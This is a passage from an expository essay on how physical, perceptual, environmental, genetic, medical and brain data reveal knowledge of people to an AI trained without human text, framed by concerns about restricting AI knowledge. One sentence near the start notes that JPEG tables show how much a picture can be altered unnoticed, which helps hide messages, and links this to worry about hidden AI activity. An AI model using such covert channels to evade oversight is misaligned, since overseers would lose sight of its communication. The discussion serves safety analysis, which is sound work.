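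A JPEG file thus holds less information about the scene than the original picture did, but it also holds some information about the viewers, because it includes the table of step sizes used to round the picture's coefficients. Deleting the table would not reliably hide the step sizes, because the coefficients of a decoded picture cluster at multiples of them, so a reasoner could often recover the table from the picture itself. The table also indicates how much software can alter a picture before people notice, which is useful for hiding a message in one. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about hidden activity therefore applies to some knowledge of the senses as well as to psychology.

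MP3 does something similar for sound by using masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* describes how encoders in the same family select what to drop. The encoder identifies the tones and noises in a short stretch of sound and calculates how much each one masks its neighbours. It combines these results with the faintest level people can hear in silence to set a threshold, then uses its bits for the sounds above it.

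Only the encoder needs this model of hearing, so an MP3 file contains the results of applying the model but not the model itself. A decoder still needs a fixed list of frequency bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly like those of the ear. The ear's bands are about 210 Hz wide near 1,400 Hz and about 3,500 Hz wide near 14,000 Hz.

### Number bases, clocks, mains and keyboards

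Some conventions have a cause in the body or in nature, but few of these causes can be inferred from the convention alone. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers. A reasoner that knew about hands from a table of glove sizes would likely make the connection. Without knowing about hands, it would find ten a strange choice, since twelve divides more easily and eight suits computers better. But the Maya, who also had ten fingers, counted in twenties.

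The division of the hour into sixty minutes goes back to Babylonian astronomers, who calculated in base sixty. Nothing in nature requires this number, and France introduced a decimal clock in 1793 but gave it up within two years. An outsider could notice that sixty is divisible by every number from one to six and guess that people valued this, but could not deduce that the division came from Babylon.

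A seven-day rhythm appears in many physical measurements, but the week's length has too many possible explanations to show why people chose it. Seven days is close to a quarter of the moon's cycle, and ancient astronomers counted seven moving lights in the sky, including the sun and moon. Either fact could suggest a seven-day week to an outsider, but other lengths are possible. The Soviet Union tried weeks of five and six days between 1929 and 1940.

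Mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz in most countries and 60 Hz in others. Eyesight and engineering explain the general range, since lamps flicker visibly at much lower frequencies and much higher ones caused trouble for early motors and long power lines. A few manufacturers chose the exact figures in the 1890s. Japan uses both because Tokyo bought German generators and Osaka bought American ones. Even without this history, the use of two values for the same job is good evidence that no law of nature fixes either.

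Part of the English keyboard's seemingly arbitrary layout comes from the alphabet. The middle row contains D, F, G, H, J, K and L in alphabetical order, which would happen by chance in only one of the 5,040 possible arrangements of those letters. Computers' character codes also list the alphabet in order, so a system trained only on technical data could work out that the keyboard's designer had started from it. Historians dispute the usual explanation for the layout, that its inventor separated common pairs of letters to stop early typewriters from jamming.

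### A colour standard and a display specification

Suppose a strong reasoner has only the CIE's colour curves and the specification of the sample display that Ahumada and colleagues describe. The specification lists the X, Y and Z values of the display's red, green and blue, and its pixel spacing, 0.028°.

The standard's curves reduce a spectrum of 471 numbers to three, so the intended viewers can tell lights apart in only three independent ways. The simplest explanation is that they have three kinds of receptor, and the display's use of three colours of light supports this. The reasoner could also conclude that the centre of the eye differs from its surroundings, because the standard has separate curves for small and large patches. The brightness values of the display's red, green and blue lights are 13.3, 48.9 and 4.7, so green supplies 73% of the brightness of white and blue only 7%.

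The matches alone don't determine the sensitivity of each receptor, because any three independent combinations of the curves predict the same matches. Vision scientists settled this partly by testing colour-blind people who lack one type of cone. A strong reasoner could narrow the options by ruling out negative sensitivities and applying any pigment chemistry it knew.

The display's pixels are 0.028° apart, so they can show at most about 18 cycles per degree, while a person with normal sight can make out about 30. The display dates from 1993, when finer screens were expensive, so the spacing reflects the price of hardware as well as the eye. The reasoner might wrongly assume that the makers chose this spacing because nobody could see finer detail.

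The two documents reveal much less about the mind. The existence of an official average implies that there were many observers, that they differed and that they cared enough about consistent colour to agree on a standard. The display suggests that they look at pictures. Neither document would reveal which colours have names, which ones people like or what they use pictures for. Colour matches show which lights look the same but not how they look, so two people whose experiences of red and green were swapped would make the same matches.

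Such curves do not fully predict even the apparent brightness of ordinary white light. At a CCPR-CIE workshop for the centenary of V(λ), Dorukalp Durmus reported an experiment in which the current standard curves predicted people's judgments well in half of the trials and newer alternatives did so in about a fifth. No curve did well in the remaining trials, possibly because the perceived brightness of a mixture of lights is not simply the sum of the brightness of each light.

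## Signs of human activity in physical and environmental measurements

Readings from thermometers and satellites can depend on people, even though nobody writes them the way someone writes a code comment or a colour standard. People heat the air, shake the ground and send out radio waves, and instruments record whatever reaches them. People also decide where to put the instruments and when to read them. A developer who trained an AI only on measurements of nature, without any code or engineering standards, would still give it traces of human life.

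The clearest sign of human activity in these measurements is a rhythm of exactly seven days. The week is a convention, and no known natural process on Earth keeps that period. The quarters of the moon come close, at about 7.38 days, but they drift a full cycle out of step with the week in about four and a half months. Sanchez-Lorenzo, Laux and colleagues (2012) explain in *Assessing large-scale weekly cycles in meteorological variables* that researchers look for weekly cycles to detect human influence on the weather because natural processes don't follow a weekly cycle.

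### Nitrogen dioxide and the day of rest

Nitrogen dioxide is a pollutant that forms when engines, boilers and power plants burn fuel. In the lower atmosphere it lasts for a day or less, so the amount over a city depends on what people there did in the past few hours. The gas absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so a satellite can measure the light that the Earth reflects and estimate how much of the gas is below.

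In *Weekly cycle of NO2 by GOME measurements* (2003), Beirle, Platt and colleagues averaged six years of satellite estimates of NO2 separately for each day of the week. In the industrial regions and cities of the United States, Europe and Japan, Sunday levels were about 25–50% below those of working days. In Israel the lowest day was Saturday. Islamic cities had a slight dip on Friday, and Chinese cities had no weekly pattern. Clouds hide the air beneath them, so cloudier Sundays could have produced a false dip, but over Germany average cloud cover was nearly the same on Sundays (45.7%) as on weekdays (45.0%).

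Later satellites could measure smaller areas. In *Satellite evidence for changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over large cities*, Stavrakou, Müller and colleagues (2020) examined 274 cities and found a statistically significant weekly minimum in NO2 in 115. In 112 of those, the minimum fell on a traditional day of rest: Sunday in 84, Friday in 20 and Saturday in 8. Several mostly Muslim countries that work from Monday to Friday, including Morocco, Turkey and Pakistan, had their minimum on Sunday. NO2 levels evidently follow the working week, so using them to infer a country's main religion would give the wrong answer for those countries.

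The most recent figures come from *Global seasonal urban, industrial, and background NO2 estimated from TROPOMI satellite observations* (Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues, 2025), which separated the emissions of 261 urban areas from those of nearby industrial plants. Urban emissions fell by 40–50% on Sundays in most developed countries and by about 30% on Fridays where Friday is the day of rest. The paper also cites ground measurements showing less nitrogen dioxide on Fridays in Egypt. The Egyptian clock changes in the time zone database are only weak evidence of a Friday day of rest, but a reasoner with both kinds of data could be fairly confident of it.

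China still had no weekly cycle, and researchers disagree about why. Beirle and colleagues thought that power plants and heavy industry, which run all week, probably dominated Chinese emissions. Fioletov and colleagues largely excluded those sources and still found no cycle. They think traffic rules are a more likely cause, since many Chinese cities ban up to half of all cars on working days, based on the last digit of the number plate, but not at weekends. The lack of a cycle could therefore mean either that people work all week or that driving is restricted on working days.

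Changes in the weekly cycle are just as easy to misread. In American cities, the Sunday level of nitrogen dioxide rose from 72% of the weekly average in 2005–2007 to 88% in 2015–2017. Stavrakou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to cleaner air. As emissions from the cities fell, a larger share of the remaining gas came from background sources that have no weekly rhythm. Without this explanation, someone might conclude from the percentages that Americans had started working on Sundays.

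A reader who knows something about how people use fuel can also infer the main source of pollution from its weekly pattern. In winter, the pollution over Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands almost disappeared on Sundays, which Beirle and colleagues took as a sign that most of it came from transport. Over Poland, Hungary and their neighbours it hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the main source there was very probably heating, which homes need every day.

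### Finding a seven-day rhythm in noisy data

A city's pollution changes so much at weekends that simple averages reveal the pattern. To find a weaker rhythm, a researcher can fit a wave with a period of seven days:

x(t) = m + a cos(2πt/7) + b sin(2πt/7) + noise

Here t is the day number and m is the average reading. If the record covers a whole number of weeks, the best estimate of a is twice the average of x(t) cos(2πt/7), and the best estimate of b uses the sine instead of the cosine. The amplitude of the wave is A = √(a² + b²), and the signs and relative sizes of a and b give the day it peaks.

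If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent from one reading to the next, the standard error of the wave's amplitude after N readings is σ√(2/N). *A heuristic derivation of the uncertainty of the frequency determination in time series data* (2008) credits the formula to Montgomery and O'Donoghue, and astronomers use it for pulsating stars. A weekly wave with an amplitude of 0.2σ would be too faint to notice on a graph.

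| Daily readings | Standard error of the amplitude | Amplitude in standard errors | Chance that noise alone gives as large a wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100σ | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 450 | 0.067σ | 3 | 1 in 90 |
| 800 | 0.050σ | 4 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.040σ | 5 | 1 in 270,000 |

So less than three and a half years of daily readings from one instrument would be enough to detect a weekly cycle at five standard errors. An analyst would not need to suspect the cycle in advance, because a 1,250-day record allows tests of only about 625 distinct periods, and the chance that noise alone would produce so strong a wave at any of them is roughly 1 in 430.

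The fit also determines the period. *Pulsation analysis and its impact on primary transit modeling in WASP-33* (2013), a study of a pulsating star, gives the standard error of the frequency as √6 σ/(π√N A T), where T is the length of the record. In the example this comes to about six minutes on a period of seven days, which rules out a quarter of the lunar month by more than eighty standard errors. A strong reasoner who knew which periods nature can produce would then have good evidence that something counts days in sevens.

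Real noise is rarely independent, because a calm or rainy spell affects several days in a row. The paper on the pulsating star gives a correction that multiplies the squared standard error by

D (√π/2) e^(−(DΔtω/4)²)

where D is the number of consecutive readings that are correlated, Δt is the time each reading covers and ω is 2π divided by the period. For daily readings and a seven-day wave, the factor is largest when spells last about three days, at roughly 1.7. Reaching five standard errors would then take about 2,100 readings instead of 1,250. Spells that last much longer do less harm, because they mostly produce swings slower than a week, which the fit can tell apart from the wave.

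Researchers have often made mistakes when testing for weekly cycles. In *Approaches to evaluating weekly cycle significance*, Daniel, Portmann and colleagues point out that every series of measurements, even a randomly generated one, has some weekly cycle. In the example above, noise alone would give a wave of about 0.05σ on average. In *Identifying weekly cycles in meteorological variables* (2012), the same researchers describe other mistakes, such as misusing a standard test of significance or choosing which region to analyse after seeing where the cycle is strong. Neighbouring weather stations also share the same weather, so a hundred stations provide fewer than a hundred independent records.

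Evidence that human activity changes the weather from day to day is mixed. Sanchez-Lorenzo and colleagues reviewed studies that reported weekly cycles in temperature, rain, hail and wind over areas much larger than cities. Other studies failed to reproduce these cycles, and their direction often differs between regions. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with invented weeks of six and eight days. If those produce equally strong cycles, the seven-day cycle is little evidence of human influence.

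An instrument's schedule can also produce a weekly pattern that looks like human activity. The satellite that Beirle and colleagues used repeated its exact path every 35 days. Because 35 is a multiple of seven, each day of the week had its own set of tracks over a given place, and averaging over six years did not remove the differences between these sets. The researchers think this is why Essen appeared unusually polluted on Tuesdays, when a single track covered most of the industrial region around it.

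A forecasting model trained on air measurements would tend to learn the weekly cycle, because omitting it makes forecasts worse. For a weekly wave of 0.2σ, the omission raises squared error by about 2%, and the increase would be much greater over a large city. Stavrakou and colleagues recommend that hand-built models of atmospheric chemistry include weekly emission cycles as standard. However, a trained model could store the cycle only as a seven-day wave, without representing people who work or rest.

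### The quiet ground of 2020

Seismometers detect human activity as well as earthquakes. *Temporal changes in anthropogenic seismic noise levels associated with economic and leisure activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes earlier work in which instruments near a city avenue detected road traffic, subway trains, rock concerts and football games. Middle frequencies are best for this because, as Science News reported, oceans and weather have more influence on lower frequencies, while sediments tend to absorb higher ones.

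High-frequency seismic noise from human activity fell by up to 50% for months during the 2020 lockdowns (Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues, 2020, *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures*). It was the longest and most prominent quiet period on record, and it was detectable hundreds of metres underground. Noise dropped significantly at 185 of 268 stations, first in China in late January, then in Europe and the rest of the world in March and April (Brogan, 2020, *COVID-19 lockdown causes 50% global reduction in human-linked Earth vibrations*).

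Seismic noise normally falls at night, at weekends, around Christmas and at Chinese New Year. Near schools and universities in Cornwall and Boston, it fell 20% more during lockdown than during ordinary school holidays. In Barbados, the noise fell by half, and flight data suggest that tourists had gone home in the weeks before the official lockdown, so dating the lockdown from the seismometer alone might put it too early.

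Lecocq and colleagues found a strong correlation between seismic noise and separate measurements of how much people moved around. This supports using the noise to measure human activity, but the noise doesn't show why activity fell. A strong reasoner could work out from the ground vibrations alone that people in most of the world became much less active within a few months, and that the change started in China. An epidemic could explain this, but so could a collapse in trade or a fuel shortage. Medical data, or a record of which kinds of places stayed busy, could help the reasoner identify the cause.

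### Bomb carbon, mains hum and a microwave oven

Nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air of the northern hemisphere. Trees absorbed it, so their rings record the rise and the slow decline after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground. Storms on the sun also produce carbon-14, but the known ones raised it by a few per cent at most. A physicist could infer an artificial source from the size of the rise, and might guess from its sudden end that people had decided to stop, but the rings don't show what the governments feared or how they reached agreement.

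A recording of birdsong made near electrical wiring may contain a faint hum at 50 or 60 Hz from the mains supply. The exact frequency varies slightly as electricity supply and demand shift, and these variations are the same across a whole power grid. Forensic examiners can compare the hum with a log of the grid's frequency to find out when someone made the recording.

For years, astronomers at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia had detected short bursts, which they named perytons, that resembled flashes from distant galaxies. The 25 published perytons had all arrived during office hours, mostly on weekdays, which suggested a human source. In *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) reported detecting three more in one week, each accompanied by emission at the frequencies that microwave ovens use.

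The researchers first heated mugs of water in microwave ovens and let the ovens finish, which produced almost nothing. When they stopped the staff kitchen's oven by opening its door early, three bright bursts appeared at exactly those moments. Most of the older bursts with long apparent delays between high and low frequencies had arrived when the telescope's receiver was in direct view of the staff kitchen. The kitchen was generally empty at weekends, and all five weekend bursts had shorter delays, consistent with ovens in the visitors' centre or the observers' quarters.

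One group of 16 bursts occurred within seven minutes on 23 June 1998. Eight of the 15 gaps between them lasted about 22 seconds, which is too regular for someone opening a door by hand. At reduced settings, the oven switches its power on and off every 22 seconds, so Petroff and colleagues concluded that someone had chosen less than full power and had also opened the door several times. Working this out 17 years later required the service manual, a map of the site and a working oven of the same kind. They never managed to reproduce bursts with the door closed, but they suggest that cooking foil caught in the door may have let the signal out.

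### Traces of the people who measure

Measurements can reveal the habits of the people who record them, even when people cannot affect the quantity being measured. For example, people who read a dial by eye tend to favour round numbers. Suppose that 20% of an observer's readings end in zero, where an unbiased instrument would give 10%, and that the other final digits are equally common. A set of 100 readings with 20 ending in zero would then be about 85 times as likely to occur with this observer as with the instrument.

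Converting between units leaves a more exact trace. If someone records temperatures in whole degrees Fahrenheit and later converts them to Celsius with one decimal place, no reading ends in .5. For example, 40, 41 and 42 °F become 4.4, 5.0 and 5.6 °C. A reasoner who noticed the missing digit could work out that the observer had used a second scale, with degrees five-ninths the size of Celsius degrees, but could not tell from the spacing where that scale had its zero.

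Rain gauge records can show when the observer was away. If nobody empties a gauge on Saturday or Sunday, Monday's figure includes three days of rain. Observers are supposed to mark such totals, but many do not. Climate researchers had selected 181 Australian gauges for their good records, yet 102 of those records contained unmarked totals. A careless reader would mistake the effect of the observer's weekly schedule for a weekly cycle in the rain.

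The locations of weather stations roughly show where people live, because most stations stand where someone could look after them. Old measurements of sea temperature follow shipping routes. They became sparse during the world wars, and the mix of ships changed. Late in the Second World War, most readings came from American ships, which mostly measured water at the engine intake. After the war, British ships returned in large numbers, and their crews measured water hauled up in buckets, which cooled on deck before it was measured. The uncorrected record therefore shows a sudden temperature drop in 1945 that did not happen. A reasoner could detect the change of method from the numbers and suspect from the gaps that something had disrupted shipping, but could not identify the war or its sides from either.

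The choice of what to measure comes closest to showing what people care about. According to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Enhanced daily rainfall dataset for Western Australia*, its makers extended the records back to 1900 and increased the number of stations from 39 to 157 so that researchers could better understand why rain was declining in the southwest and increasing in the northwest. Someone evidently thought this question was worth the work. The main task of the instrument that Beirle and colleagues used was to measure ozone. A reasoner who knew that ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which damages living cells, could guess why the instrument's makers cared about measuring it.

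Measurements of nature can show when people are active, where they live and how closely they coordinate, and some identify a particular community's day of rest. They can also support guesses about what people need. They contain very little about what people believe, what they overlook or how one person might mislead another, and an ordinary login page reveals more about those subjects than years of satellite data.

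## Biomedical, genetic and brain data as direct knowledge of people

Medicine, human genetics and neuroscience measure people on purpose. A developer can remove the comments from a program without breaking it, but hospital records would be empty without the information about patients. An AI that designs drugs needs data on what damages the human liver. A developer who wants to keep knowledge of people out of a domain-restricted AI therefore has to exclude much of biomedicine. Protein folding, Hubinger's example, is a partial exception because the same chemistry governs it in every organism.

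Leakage can still happen in these fields, when data that describe one thing about people reveal another. For example, a clinic may photograph a patient's eye to look for damage from diabetes, and software can work out the patient's sex from the same photograph.

### Population history from one genome

Each person has two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent. At any given place, both copies descend from a single copy in some distant ancestor. Li and Durbin (2011), in *Inference of human population history from individual whole-genome sequences*, showed how to use the ages of these shared ancestors to estimate how large the population was at different times. Their method works roughly as follows:

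1. Software divides the genome into bins of 100 letters and marks every bin in which the two copies differ.
2. The density of marked bins shows how old the shared ancestor is. Mutations accumulate separately on the two lines of descent, so if a share d of the letters differ and μ is the mutation rate per letter per generation, the ancestor lived about T = d/2μ generations ago. Li and Durbin took μ to be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. One difference per 1,000 letters then means 20,000 generations, or 500,000 years at 25 years each.
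3. Parents shuffle their two copies when they make eggs and sperm, so neighbouring stretches of the genome can have different shared ancestors. A hidden Markov model, which infers a series of unseen states from visible data, estimates the age of the ancestor along the genome and the places where it changes.
4. In a population of N people, two lines of descent meet in any given generation with probability 1/(2N). They meet sooner in a small population, so if unusually many stretches have ancestors from the same period, the population was small then.

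The software starts by assuming a constant population size, then adjusts the size in each period until the model fits the genome. N is the "effective" size, meaning the size of an idealised population with the same amount of genetic shuffling and loss. It is usually well below the number of people alive.

One genome is enough because it contains hundreds of thousands of independent stretches, each with its own ancestor. Li and Durbin found that the effective population of the ancestors of Europeans and East Asians fell from 13,500 about 150,000 years ago to 1,200 between 40,000 and 20,000 years ago. At 1,200 people, two lines of descent that were still separate had a 28% chance of reaching a common ancestor during those 20,000 years, compared with 3% at 13,500, so the fall is clearly detectable in the genome. The effective population of the ancestors of the Yoruba of West Africa fell less,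 from 16,100 to 5,700.

The method reveals little about the past 20,000 years, and it blurs sudden changes. When Li and Durbin simulated an instant tenfold drop in population, the software spread it over tens of thousands of years. An apparent rise in population between 60,000 and 250,000 years ago may instead reflect separate groups that later mixed. In *A practical introduction to sequentially Markovian coalescent methods*, Mather, Traves and Ho (2019) warn that such results are hard to interpret without understanding the theory and its confounding factors. *Not Just Ne Ne-More* describes successors that combine several genomes, typically up to eight, to study more recent times.

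The dates also depend on the mutation rate, which cannot be determined from the genome. Later counts of new mutations in children gave roughly half the rate that Li and Durbin used, which would double every date and population size. A strong reasoner with one genome and no mutation rate could therefore recover the shape of the curve, including the tenfold fall, but not when the fall happened or how many people were left. It also could not tell from the curve that some of these people had left Africa.

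### From DNA to places and traits

A reader can also learn where people come from by comparing many genomes. Novembre, Johnson and colleagues studied 1,387 Europeans in *Genes mirror geography within Europe*, using 197,146 places in the genome where people's DNA varies. They used principal components analysis, which finds the few combinations of these variations that best capture the differences between people. When they plotted each person by the two strongest combinations, the plot resembled a map of Europe, with Iberia, Italy and Cyprus in recognisable positions. Even French, German and Italian speakers within Switzerland fell into different areas of the plot.

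The two combinations account for only 0.45% of the genetic variation in the sample. Any single place in the genome gives almost no information about origin, but people mostly have children with others who live nearby, so slight differences build up in the same direction at a great many places. Using only the two numbers for each person, Novembre and colleagues could place half of the people within 310 km of their reported origin and 90% within 700 km in populations with more than six people in the sample. Across all populations, the figures were 540 km and 840 km. They left out people whose grandparents came from different places, whom the method typically places somewhere between those origins.

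The researchers needed people's reported origins to convert genetic positions into latitudes and longitudes. Without those origins, a reasoner would not know the scale or orientation of the genetic points, but might still match them to a map. *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography* aligned genetic and geographic positions using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and resizes one set of points until it lies as close as possible to another. The analysis used known pairs of points, without which matching would be harder and many wrong matches might look plausible.

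Predicting a person's traits from DNA is harder than predicting where their grandparents lived. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts molecular effects, such as how active a gene will be in a given tissue. Its predictions are less reliable for DNA switches more than about 100,000 letters from the gene they control, and DeepMind did not design or validate it for predictions about individuals. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute trained on DNA from across the living world, can often distinguish harmful mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 from harmless ones without using any medical labels.

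Neither model predicts personality or even height from a genome, since such traits also depend on development and surroundings. The best predictions of height simply add up thousands of small genetic effects, which geneticists estimated from the DNA and measured heights of more than five million people. Even a million genomes would not be enough to estimate these effects without records of people's heights. The predictions account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only 10–20% in other groups.

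### Hidden attributes in medical images

Ophthalmologists did not expect a photograph of the retina to show a patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017 preprint, published 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on those of other patients.

The networks predicted sex from the photographs with an AUC of 0.97, meaning they would give a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For current smoking the AUC was 0.71. Age predictions were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for always guessing the average age. For body mass index, the networks did little better than guessing the average, with an error of 3.29 instead of 3.62. *Prediction of Cardiovascular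 Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports similar figures from a later attempt: 0.95 for sex, 0.69 for smoking and an error of 2.8 years for age.

Poplin and colleagues then trained smaller networks that highlight the parts of a picture they rely on. The highlights for age and smoking tended to fall on blood vessels, and those for sex mainly on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The highlights show where the information is, but not which features of those areas carry it.

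In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. AUCs were 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers could not identify which part of the images the predictions depended on.

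Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave at most 0.65. Removing bone density information from chest X-rays made little difference. When the researchers trained a network on patients with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC fell to 0.75, which suggests that disease played some part. But the usual network still reached 0.94 among patients with no abnormal findings.

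They also degraded the images:

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Resolution cut to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64–0.72 |
| Most important regions covered up | at least 0.67 |
| Resolution cut to 4 × 4 pixels | better than chance |

In most cases, the networks predicted almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They still succeeded after a filter had removed everything except fine texture, when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the predictions to any one region, level of detail or bodily difference, and they doubt that anyone could reliably remove the information from the images.

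Other researchers suspect that such networks detect race indirectly. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested a network on ultrasound videos of the heart. Its predictions of age and sex worked at other hospitals, but its predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the network was detecting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples.

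This explanation fits the X-ray results less well, because those networks kept AUCs above 0.9 when Gichoya and colleagues tested them on other hospitals' patients. They also worked when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. Gichoya and colleagues accept that the networks may still combine many weak clues. Such clues need not be anatomical. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

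In all of these studies, researchers trained the networks on scans labelled with the correct answers. An AI trained on unlabelled scans could easily discover that patients fall into two groups that correspond to sex, especially if it also had anatomical data. Race is a social category that countries define differently, so the scans alone would not show which of many slight differences people treat as important.

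### Words from brain recordings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain. It is good at showing where activity occurs, but it is slow. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) points out that each fMRI image reflects all the words a person has heard over several seconds, so the image alone cannot be used to separate them. A decoder has to get the missing information from another source.

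*How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (2024) explains how the best-known fMRI decoder does this. Researchers first train a model in the opposite direction, to predict brain activity from words. A language model then proposes ways to continue the sentence, and the decoder keeps the few candidates whose predicted activity best matches the scan. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

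P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

The last term comes from the language model and can easily dominate. Suppose a scan fits "boat" twice as well as "goat", and the language model assigns "boat" 500 times the probability of "goat" after "they rowed across in a". The odds are then 1,000 to 1 for "boat", with the scan contributing one bit of evidence and the language model about nine.

Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published this decoder in 2023. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), they scanned three people listening to 16 hours of spoken stories, then tested the decoder on new stories. It reproduced some phrases exactly but more often captured only the gist. When a participant heard someone say they didn't have a driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't started learning to drive. By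 several measures it did much better than chance. It could also identify which of five short stories a person was imagining, and it produced rough descriptions of silent films.

A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and participants could defeat it by silently naming animals. The first protection has since weakened. According to *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, researchers have transferred decoders trained on stories to new people by comparing brain responses to silent films, although the new person still has to watch the films in a scanner.

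Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is fast enough to follow single keystrokes. Meta's Brain2Qwerty uses MEG to decode what people type. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first version, in which volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the letters. The system used half a second of brain activity around each keystroke and got 29% of characters wrong on average, or 18% for the best participant.

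The second version used 22,000 sentences from nine people, each recorded for ten hours. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system got 39% of words wrong on average. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 78% of words right for the best participant, compared with 8% for other methods that don't require surgery. The volunteers were moving their fingers, so the system decodes language a person is already expressing, which is easier than decoding private thought. Implants do better. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that two paralysed people who attempted to type reached up to 22 words per minute.

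Scores in this field are hard to compare. In the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that picking a word from a list, transcribing exactly and capturing the gist require different tests. For example, the system in *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) ranked the right word among its top ten 64% of the time, but that score is a poor guide to how many words it would transcribe correctly.

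Some of the apparent progress in decoding text from brain recordings may not come from brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) examined decoders that receive recordings already cut up to match the words a person heard. Decoding the words of a passage together instead of one at a time raised accuracy from 9.5% to 22.3%. The researchers also tried joint decoding on artificial signals unrelated to brain activity, to test whether it uses information from the brain. The decoders may also use timing, since the cuts presumably show how long each word lasted. Combined with information about which words tend to follow one another, those lengths could help a lot in identifying the words.

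### Pictures, and what the decoders already knew

Researchers mostly use the Natural Scenes Dataset to train decoders that reconstruct pictures from brain scans. According to *Neurons++* (2026), the dataset covers eight people, each scanned for 30 to 40 hours while looking at thousands of photographs. Researchers usually keep the 1,000 photographs shared across participants for testing. Brain-IT, covered in Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* (November 2026), predicts the picture's broad layout and content from the scan, then passes both to an AI image generator.

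Pictures decoded from brain scans can look very close to the originals, but the usual scores are lenient. According to *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025), a common one checks whether the original picture is more similar to its own decoded version than to one decoded from a randomly chosen scan. The comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to items so that similar items get similar numbers. A decoder that produced the same dog for every picture of a dog would often pass, and random guessing would pass half the time.

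Nearly all of these systems rely on models that had already learned from human material:

| Decoder | What it recovers | What it takes from human material |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Huth's, as explained in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* | Gist of stories | A language model proposes every word |
| Brain2Qwerty 1, as Dolan describes it | Typed characters | A model trained on Spanish Wikipedia corrects the letters |
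| Brain2Qwerty 2, from Zhang and colleagues | Typed sentences | A large language model adds the context |
| MEG2text, from Yang and Duan | Ranked lists of words | Language-model scores adjust the ranking |
| Brain-IT, as Live Science describes it | Pictures seen | An image generator draws the result |

A domain-restricted AI would lack this help, so it would decode much less from the same scans. But a decoder's training data also include the sentences or photographs. A system trained on the Brain2Qwerty data would probably learn more about people from 22,000 typed sentences than from the magnetic readings. From the readings alone, it could find rhythms and repeated patterns but could not learn what they meant.

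### Bodies, minds and data from other species

Genomes and medical scans mainly reveal facts about people's bodies and identities, and show little about how people think. A genome identifies its owner, unless they have an identical twin, and helps identify relatives who never gave a sample. Brain recordings contain traces of thought, but current decoders recover only what someone is hearing, seeing or typing, not what that person will believe or overlook, which is the kind of knowledge that worries Kumar and Garrabrant.

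Training a model only on data from other species would exclude human languages, institutions and individuals, but much less about human bodies, because people share ancestors with every other animal. Human and chimpanzee DNA differs in about 1% of letters where the two line up. Geneticists treat mutations that are common in other primates as probably harmless in people, and a model could make the same inference in reverse. From data on apes and monkeys alone, it could learn about three-cone colour vision, long childhoods and the need for sleep.

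Data on ape behaviour would also reveal something about minds. In experiments, low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant rival could not see, an example of exploiting what another animal doesn't know. It is uncertain how far this applies to people, and the reasoner would first need to know that another intelligent ape existed.

Animal genomes can hold clues about people. Breeders make a standard laboratory mouse strain by mating brothers with sisters for at least twenty generations, which leaves the two copies of its genome almost identical. Li and Durbin's method works on any species with two copies of its genome, and in such a mouse it would find very recent shared ancestors almost everywhere in the genome. That pattern would be very unusual in a wild population, so it would suggest that people had controlled the breeding. Body lice live in clothing, so geneticists have used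 their split from head lice to estimate when people began to wear clothes.

Even microbial genome data can contain human genetic information. Researchers have found human DNA in more than 2,000 published genomes of bacteria and similar organisms, most likely from the people who handled the samples.

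## Scientific papers and proof libraries as records of human thought

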